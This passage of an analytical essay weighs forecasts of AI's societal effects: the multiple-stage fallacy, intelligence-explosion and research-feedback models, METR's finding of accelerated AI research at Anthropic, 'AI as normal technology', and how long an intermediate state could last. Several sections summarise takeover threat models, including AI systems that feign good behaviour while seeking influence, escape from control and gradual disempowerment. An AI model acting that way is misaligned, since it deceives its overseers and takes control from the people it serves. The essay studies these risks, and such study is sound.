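The opposite mistake makes an outcome look negligible by breaking it into steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *the multiple stage fallacy* uses an example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total probability of about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two. The probability on prediction markets was 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

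Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, identified three errors in arguments that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. People forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages have already happened, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they avoid assigning very high probabilities to individual stages. These errors can make any outcome look nearly impossible if it is split into enough stages.

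An example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages. There is a 20% chance that the candidate is strong and passes each stage with a probability of 90%, and an 80% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with a probability of 40%. Before the contest, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%. The chance of passing all six is 11%, about seven times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying the six 50% figures together. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong and has a 72% chance of passing the last two.

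Either side of the AI debate can misuse this method by listing many conditions for an outcome it doubts and multiplying their probabilities. A sceptic can do this with the steps to superintelligence. Someone who dismisses intermediate outcomes can list six conditions for them, such as AI becoming very capable, research feedback staying weak and states keeping their authority. If each condition is given a probability of 70%, the probability of an intermediate outcome is 12%, but it rises to 53% if each is given 90%.

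Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people for later revival) an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that the method is useful because it makes a forecaster think through the steps and helps against overoptimistic planning. He also said that the cryonics figures were conditional on the earlier stages, and asked for more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. The arithmetic is valid when every probability is properly conditional and every stage is necessary. The wiki article *multiple stage fallacy* is more cautious than Yudkowsky. It calls the fallacy "purported" and allows that Silver may have been right to give Trump low odds at the start.

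*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a forecaster can make an outcome look likely by listing many alternative routes to it. Ten independent routes to catastrophe give a combined probability of about 40% if each has a 5% chance, but just under 10% if each has a 1% chance. Few people can reliably tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk, so the total depends largely on how many routes the forecaster lists.

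### Checking a forecast against its own list

A forecaster can guard against these effects by fixing the categories, with their dates and definitions, before giving any probabilities. Adding levels to a favoured part of the range afterwards removes this protection. The order of questions also matters. The model in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) includes a pull towards the answers experts gave to earlier questions.

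Repeating the forecast with a second list of outcomes also helps, preferably with different people, since anyone who remembers their first answers may make the new ones match. Suppose one group gives the middle 16% on the three-outcome list, and a similar group gives it 22.5% on the list with three intermediate levels. The middle's equal share rose by 27 points and the answer rose by about 7, so w is roughly 0.25. Removing the pull toward equal shares leaves an underlying belief of about 10%. If the two answers are far apart, neither is very reliable.

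Finally, a forecaster needs separate evidence for the probability of each outcome. One who gives the middle 33% should be able to explain why it is not 10%, and so should one who gives it 2%. Dickens offered an explanation in reply to Hodz, writing that uneven progress is conceivable, but that AI that could replace all programmers and speed up mathematics would have exactly the skills needed to improve AI, and would soon be able to do the remaining jobs as well. The truth of this claim about how AI develops does not depend on how anyone divides up the outcomes.

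## Arguments that AI progress will jump past the middle

Dickens's claim that an AI good enough to replace programmers would soon do everything else belongs to an old line of argument. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

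Yudkowsky later popularised the name recursive self-improvement for this process and debated it in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could go from below human level to overwhelming power in weeks or less. Hanson also expected AI to make the economy grow many times faster, but he thought many firms would trade improvements, so no project would leave all the others behind.

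Good's conclusion needs a further premise. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the process. Today's case for skipping intermediate outcomes combines Good's argument with two others, one about the generality of AI and one about thresholds.

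### Generality

The argument from generality has three premises:

1. An AI that can do a large share of intellectual work has a general ability, not a collection of separate skills.
2. The tasks it still fails at need more of the same ability.
3. Developers will soon be able to supply more of it.

If all three are true, the period in which AI does much of the work but not yet almost all of it will be short. Dickens applies this argument to meat grown from cells and rejects forecasts in which AGI solves the technical problems while regulation still holds the product back.

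The second premise is the doubtful one, because AI's abilities are uneven. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that the best models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Among recent models, that length has doubled about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker where the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or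 slow to confirm. The update still emphasises speed in its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

Dickens replies that coding and mathematics are the very skills that speed up AI research. This argument allows for uneven ability, but it requires those skills to be enough. AI research also includes designing good evaluations, which is one of the things models did badly. If people must do 10 days of a 100-day research project themselves, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. The limit rises to 20 times if people must do five days and 100 times if they must do one. Uneven ability therefore slows research a great deal only while a sizeable part of the work still needs people.

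*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency gives more AI research per unit of computing power, and greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, those that only people can do remain a bottleneck if only efficiency improves.

Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will instead get rapidly better at AI research without improving much at the broader range of valuable work. AI would then be extremely capable in one field while its effects on society stayed intermediate. Dickens would have to show that skill at improving AI carries over to nursing, diplomacy and laboratory work, which present evidence does not establish.

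### Thresholds

According to the threshold argument, AI can improve smoothly and still change society suddenly, because a capability matters little until it passes a critical point and a great deal afterwards. Malcolm Murray gives coding and image generation as examples, although he thinks forecasters are overlooking intermediate outcomes. To conclude that AI progress will jump past the middle, one must also assume that many important capabilities will pass their critical points at about the same time and that people will then adopt them quickly.

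An apparent jump in AI progress can come from a sudden change in the technology, from a change in its usefulness or from how progress is measured. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 8% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 95% of the time. An employer would see a useless tool become a dependable one. Over the same period, the AI's score would rise by about five percentage points on a test that counted correct steps and by about 87 points on a test that counted finished jobs.

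Measures of AI progress disagree in this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four metrics, around the time that models that reason at length before answering appeared. A single straight line best fitted the fourth metric, which was built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused their training on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for this metric, which may be too little to reveal a change of pace.

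Adoption figures need similar care, because total revenue growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026 data. But Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if two firms start with 90% and 10% of sales and steadily grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined sales grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

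The main objection is that different tasks have different critical points. In an economy with 1,000 kinds of task, each might switch from human to machine in a single month. If the switches were spread evenly over 20 years, about four would happen each month, and society would change gradually. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this side in their 2025 newsletter post *AGI is not a milestone*, whose subtitle denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

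Defenders of the argument can answer that the switches will cluster if many tasks require the same missing ability, such as learning on the job. They can also say that automating AI research is the most important threshold, because crossing it could help AI reach all the others sooner.

### The mathematics of research feedback

Research feedback is the process in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Ord and others model it with an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for the growth of technology:

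dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ measures the return to research effort, and is at most 1 but lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

Now let AI do all the research. Ord treats A as the efficiency of AI software, so the amount of AI labour equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting L = C · A into the equation and dividing by A gives:

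growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, A's growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 1/2^(λ−β) times as long as the last. If λ − β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so a first doubling of 12 months is followed by doublings of 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and so on. Together, the doublings take 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, at which point growth in the model becomes unbounded. If λ − β is −0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last.

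| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Unbounded growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.1 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 0 | Equally long | 10 years | Never |
| −0.1 | 1.07 times as long | 14 years | Never |
| −0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | Never |

Much of the debate is about whether λ − β is above or below zero, but its size matters at least as much for forecasting intermediate outcomes. Raising it from −0.1 to 0.1 turns a process that slows down into one that explodes, but only halves the time ten doublings take. So a forecaster could expect an explosion and still expect years of intermediate outcomes first.

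Ord expects something to stop the real process before A becomes infinite, as crowding stops the exponential growth of a population. The model covers only efficiency, meaning more AI labour from the same chips. AI could also do research that makes AI more intelligent, so Ord suggests treating the model as something like a lower bound.

### Computing power and experiment time

Ord's own argument is about how long each AI takes to help build a better one. Unbounded growth requires that time to shrink towards zero, but training runs and experiments take time however clever the researcher is. As a rough illustration, suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. With λ − β at 0.5, ten doublings then take 49 months instead of 40, and after the first five doublings A grows 16-fold a year. With this minimum, A never becomes infinite, but the arrival of very powerful AI is hardly delayed.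 Ord warns that larger improvements from one release to the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by AIs of intermediate power.

Scarce computing power could matter more, since researchers need it to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Suppose β is 0.5. If progress depended on labour alone, with λ equal to 1, then λ − β would be 0.5 and growth would become unbounded in 41 months. If progress also depended on research compute, and that compute stayed fixed, the exponent on AI labour would be only 0.55. The difference would then be 0.05, and growth would take about 29 years to become unbounded. In the past, however, better algorithms have also reduced the compute that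 experiments need. If they kept doing so in step with A, the difference would return to 0.5.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute need not prevent an intelligence explosion. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are such strong complements that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. The limited data on compute and wages do not settle which model is right.

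Estimates of the returns to research are just as uncertain. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using a measure r that passes 1 when λ passes β. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, have very wide ranges and rest on poor data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that a software-driven explosion is possible. It stresses that developers can use improved software almost at once, whereas they usually have to wait years for factories to produce better hardware.

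Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the supply of human labour and training compute stopped growing. They calculated that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. On that estimate, made in September 2026, the feedback from AI to AI research was too weak to sustain an acceleration, but they also found that it was strengthening.

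### The evidence from Anthropic

In November 2026 better evidence arrived from inside a leading AI company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 members of staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

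- On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.
- Anthropic's version of the Epoch index gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.
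- METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.
- AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

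The speed-up surprised people who study the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves became. Progress comes from both algorithms and training compute, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally reported. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

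Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but research compute, which is used to run experiments, is separate. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more research compute. Once Tadepalli accounts for that growth, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This matters for the feedback argument because an acceleration that depends on buying ever more chips is limited by the supply of chips and money. METR's finding is also compatible with the September estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, because Anthropic's progress sped up while its other inputs were growing, and their test concerns what would happen if those inputs stayed fixed.

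Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI's research work is a plausible cause. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already met the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November,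 it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

All this makes strong research feedback much more believable than it was a year earlier. But researchers cannot determine λ − β from a doubling of speed alone. They would also need to know whether the next doubling of capability takes less time than the last when compute stays fixed.

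### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the inference that faster AI progress will suddenly transform society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they restate their central idea that a long chain of causes separates what AI can do from its effects on society, and that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it.

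The chain has four stages. Developers create a capability and then turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan, in conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of language models leading to AI code editors, then to individuals making simple apps, and eventually to extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models do little to raise the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. AI also tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier computers had already made efficient, while the bottlenecks are regulation and other outside constraints.

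Narayanan and Kapoor think statistics on rapid adoption are misleading because they count access instead of use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on a given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year. These figures date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from them how fast people will adopt the much stronger systems released since.

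The guide gives a similar reason for doubting that research feedback will lead to superintelligence: improving an AI's technical design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying it. Its authors also doubt that intelligence confers unlimited power. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

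Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, and that doing so does not look particularly hard. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, such as what its owners allow it to do, so it cannot escape them by redesigning itself. The guide acknowledges that a person could accept the argument about slow diffusion and reject this one about control. On that view, AI could cause a catastrophe even if it had so far changed the economy only gradually.

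One could reply that some AI needs very little diffusion, because an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or regulators. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic already does. If those models became capable enough to escape control, or to do the work of adapting other organisations to AI, slow adoption elsewhere would offer less protection. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

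### Why they see no middle ground

The usual contrast is with *AI 2027*, a scenario also published in April 2025, in which automating AI research soon leads to superintelligence. Many readers have looked for a position between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor think finding one is surprisingly hard, because each is a coherent worldview with its own account of how technology affects society. Someone who picks pieces from both risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Narayanan and Kapoor infer that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong.

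This claim is about theories, and it doesn't support the claim that intermediate outcomes are unlikely. Their own theory predicts an intermediate outcome, large but gradual change with recognisable institutions, and they suggest that this theory may already be the moderate position people are looking for. A forecaster who is unsure which theory is right can average the probabilities each one implies without blending the theories themselves.

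Their view is hard to score, though. When asked about 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such detailed forecasts make sense only within the rival worldview. They also call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction.

### What the two sides agreed

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The statement's central idea is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they can do, but faster and more cheaply.

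Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. They expected strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025. They thought AI might soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but still be unable to book a flight as reliably as a travel agent could at the end of 2029. AI can do a task well on average and still fail badly in rare cases. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

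They still disagreed about what happens next. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. They thought developers could not build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. The two sides also differed on control, with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expecting methods other than alignment to fail as AIs became increasingly superhuman.

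The statement predicted that automating parts of AI research would speed up the whole only modestly, because something else would become the bottleneck. That shared prediction already looks doubtful, since METR estimated a year later that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed while AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own. However, the more detailed *AI 2027* view, given in a footnote, is that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it takes a long time to go from matching top experts at most jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs. So even forecasters who expect superintelligence allow for a period when AI has changed society greatly but not yet remade it.

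## Whether an intermediate state could last

If AI is likely to go through an intermediate period even on the way to superintelligence, the probability of an intermediate outcome at a given date depends on how long that period lasts. Evidence that AI will advance gradually does not settle how long the period will last, because gradual progress can still lead to an extreme outcome.

### A gradual path to an extreme end

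Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He was the leading defender of a gradual "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

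Christiano's gradual takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. The world economy now takes about 20 years to double, and doubling in four means growth of 19% a year. If a two-year doubling and a one-year doubling came next, output would grow eightfold in seven years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

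In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

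Christiano had also changed his view of how AI would progress. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that six months of fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade or so. His 2026 warning is therefore weak evidence about where gradual progress leads.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways that gradual change could end with people losing control over society's direction. In the first, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, than the things they actually want. Companies, police forces and legislatures come to depend on systems that raise the measured numbers, partly by manipulating people. Citizens do get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, but human reasoning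 slowly loses its influence over where society is heading. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In the second, AI systems that seek influence behave well for as long as that helps them. After years of smooth change, a war or cyberattack sets off many failures at once, and people lose control for good.

AI could also reach an intermediate outcome suddenly, if it jumped to matching people at most intellectual work and then hardly improved for decades.

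### Bostrom's long-run argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), gave a general reason to think that intermediate states are temporary. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted the possible futures into four families: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau, and a "posthuman" condition in which technology has radically changed human life. He argued that the longer the period considered, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the narrow band between extinction and posthumanity. The case against a permanent plateau has three main premises:

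1. The laws of physics allow a posthuman condition.
2. Reaching it is a matter of many feasible steps, so difficulty can delay it but not prevent it.
3. People will not give up the relevant technologies everywhere and for good.

Bostrom considered that the second premise could fail if some systems are too complex and too intolerant of error to build by trial and error. But such a barrier would have to block every route, including AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, which he thought unlikely. On the third premise, he pointed out that a ban would have to last for tens of thousands of years, and that a single country or underground movement could break it. Enforcing the ban with mind control or total surveillance might itself change human life enough for it to count as posthuman.

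These are good reasons to doubt that a plateau would last 100,000 years, the sort of period Bostrom had in mind when he discussed extinction, but they have very little bearing on what to expect in 2045. Bostrom set timescales aside when he dismissed technical difficulty, but a difficulty that takes 80 years to overcome would determine whether most of the forecasts people now argue about come true.

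### How long the middle holds

Suppose an intermediate state has a fixed probability h of ending in any given year. The chance that it still holds after T years is:

P(still intermediate after T years) = (1 − h)^T

| Chance of ending each year | Still holds after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% | Practically zero |

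If an intermediate state began in 2026 and had a 5% chance of ending each year, it would probably still hold in 2036 but would very likely be gone by 2076.

Christiano's estimates fall near the table's two higher rates. In September 2026 he put the risk of losing control at 4% over one year and 15% over three years, and the three-year figure averages 5.3% a year. A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year. Those figures cover only takeovers, but a superintelligence that stayed under control could also remake society. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

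Nobody knows h, and this uncertainty makes a long intermediate period more likely than the average rate suggests. If a forecaster gives even odds to annual rates of 1% and 20%, the average is 10.5%. At a steady 10.5%, the state would have a 0.4% chance of lasting 50 years. But the forecaster should average the two survival chances instead of the two rates, which gives 30%, nearly all of it from the 1% case. If the state lasted 20 years, the forecaster could be about 99% sure that the lower rate was correct.

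The rate could also change. Bostrom noted that a civilisation confined to a narrow range will leave it with probability one, unless the chance of leaving falls towards zero quickly enough. How quickly matters a great deal:

- If h starts at 5% and falls by a tenth of its value every year, the state has a 60% chance of lasting forever.
- If h is 5% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the state is certain to end eventually. Yet it has a 49% chance of lasting a million years.

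So the mathematical result that a state must end can be true and still be useless to a forecaster.

### What could hold it in place

Shortages of chips, power or data could limit how much AI speeds up AI research for years. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call a lasting scientific barrier a "technical plateau". They mention two reasons to expect one: larger language models may never learn to plan, and human-written training data may run out. They think these reasons bear more on the next few decades than on the next few millennia, but the next few decades are what matter for most AI forecasts. They also warn that a plateau at human level might not be safe, because millions of human-level AIs could control much of the economy and many weapons.

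**Regulation or an agreed pause.** Cappelen and colleagues look for a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years. Such a ban has to be an equilibrium, meaning that the parties have no reason to abandon it. If governments allow current systems but forbid stronger ones, the line between them is fuzzy. Banning all machine learning, or even programming languages, would be clearer but far more drastic. Under any of these bans, each country and company would still want the benefits of better AI.

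A temporary pause can still matter. Suppose it cuts the annual chance that the intermediate state ends from 20% to 2% for 15 years. The chance that the state lasts those 15 years rises from 3.5% to 74%. If the annual chance of it ending then returns to 20%, the chance that it lasts all 25 years is 8%. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

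If rival companies and states run many AIs, the AIs may check one another, and no single system could easily seize power. Lovre similarly expects the future to remain a compromise between many parties. This protection is weaker if the systems share the same faults, as in Christiano's story of failures that spread from one system to the next. Competition also gives every firm a reason to hand more decisions to AI, so it could make a sudden takeover less likely and a slow loss of human influence more likely.

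People may go on preferring human teachers, nurses and musicians, but they need money to pay them, and most people get their money from wages. If AI takes most other jobs, the demand for human work will depend on people's income from investments or the state.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a jump in AI capability or any plot by AI systems. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers and thinkers. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work also has a reason to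 keep them productive and cooperative. That reason weakens once AI can replace people, much as governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can outbid them.

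The early years could look ordinary. Suppose people direct 99% of all spending and AI systems direct 1%, and that human-directed spending grows by 3% a year while AI-directed spending grows by 30%.

| Years from the start | Human-directed spending, compared with the start | Share of all spending that AI directs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1% |
| 10 | 1.3 times | 9% |
| 20 | 1.8 times | 52% |
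| 30 | 2.4 times | 92% |

Total growth rises only from 3.3% to about 5.5% a year over the first decade, and people never get poorer. These growth rates are invented, and AI-directed spending might well level off. But the table has no year in which the intermediate state obviously ends, so a fixed yearly chance of ending describes this route badly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to stop the process even if they noticed it, because a remedy in one area can weaken them in another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They also expect most limits on AI's influence to be temporary fixes, because a country that gives up the economic benefits may fall behind countries that don't.

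*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a strong case that these pressures exist, but a weaker one that they will prevail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A depression, a revolt or a war over the lost jobs might interrupt that progress long before people lost their influence. Such a crisis might also lead to a different extreme.

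Scholars also disagree about whether the end state is a catastrophe. Suppose that in 2070 AI systems hold political power, while people live comfortably and make their own choices in private life. Cappelen and colleagues would count this as survival, because their definition of existential risk excludes loss of political control alone. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an existential catastrophe if the loss were permanent. Elections and courts might still exist in form, so someone who looked only at the institutions could call the outcome intermediate. Forecasters could reduce the ambiguity by agreeing in advance on measures like those Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of the economy or the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

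### The value of surviving futures

How good a surviving future would be is a separate question from how much AI changes it. Forethought examines and rejects one reason to expect only extremes of value, the claim that any society that survives will very likely converge on a near-best form. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wrote in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that even if humanity survives, "we probably just get a future that's a small fraction as good" as was possible. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) compares a near-best future to an uninhabited island, which an expedition is more likely to reach if the island is large and close, if the navigation is good, or if only some of the crew need to land.

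Whether the value of the future is likely to fall in the middle depends heavily on how the parts of a good future combine. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats value as a product of factors. Suppose there are five independent factors, such as freedom or the treatment of digital minds, and each is equally likely to land anywhere from 0% to 100% of its best level. If the value of the future is the average of the five, about 95% of surviving futures fall between a quarter and three-quarters of the best. If it is their product, only 1.4% do, and just over half are worth less than 1% of the best.

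A future of middling value could also last. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, so humanity might settle permanently into a future that is neither worthless nor close to ideal. A commenter on the paper's Effective Altruism Forum version defended a weaker two-peaked view, on which most possible lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been.

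A future that achieves only a low percentage of what a great future could need not mean a bad life for anyone. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against imagining such futures as barren, since even today's world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

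## The record of confident predictions about technology

Much of the argument about AI's future depends on premises that nobody can test yet, but earlier predictions about technology can be tested. Researchers have checked which of more than a thousand dated predictions came true. Few of these predictions came with a probability.

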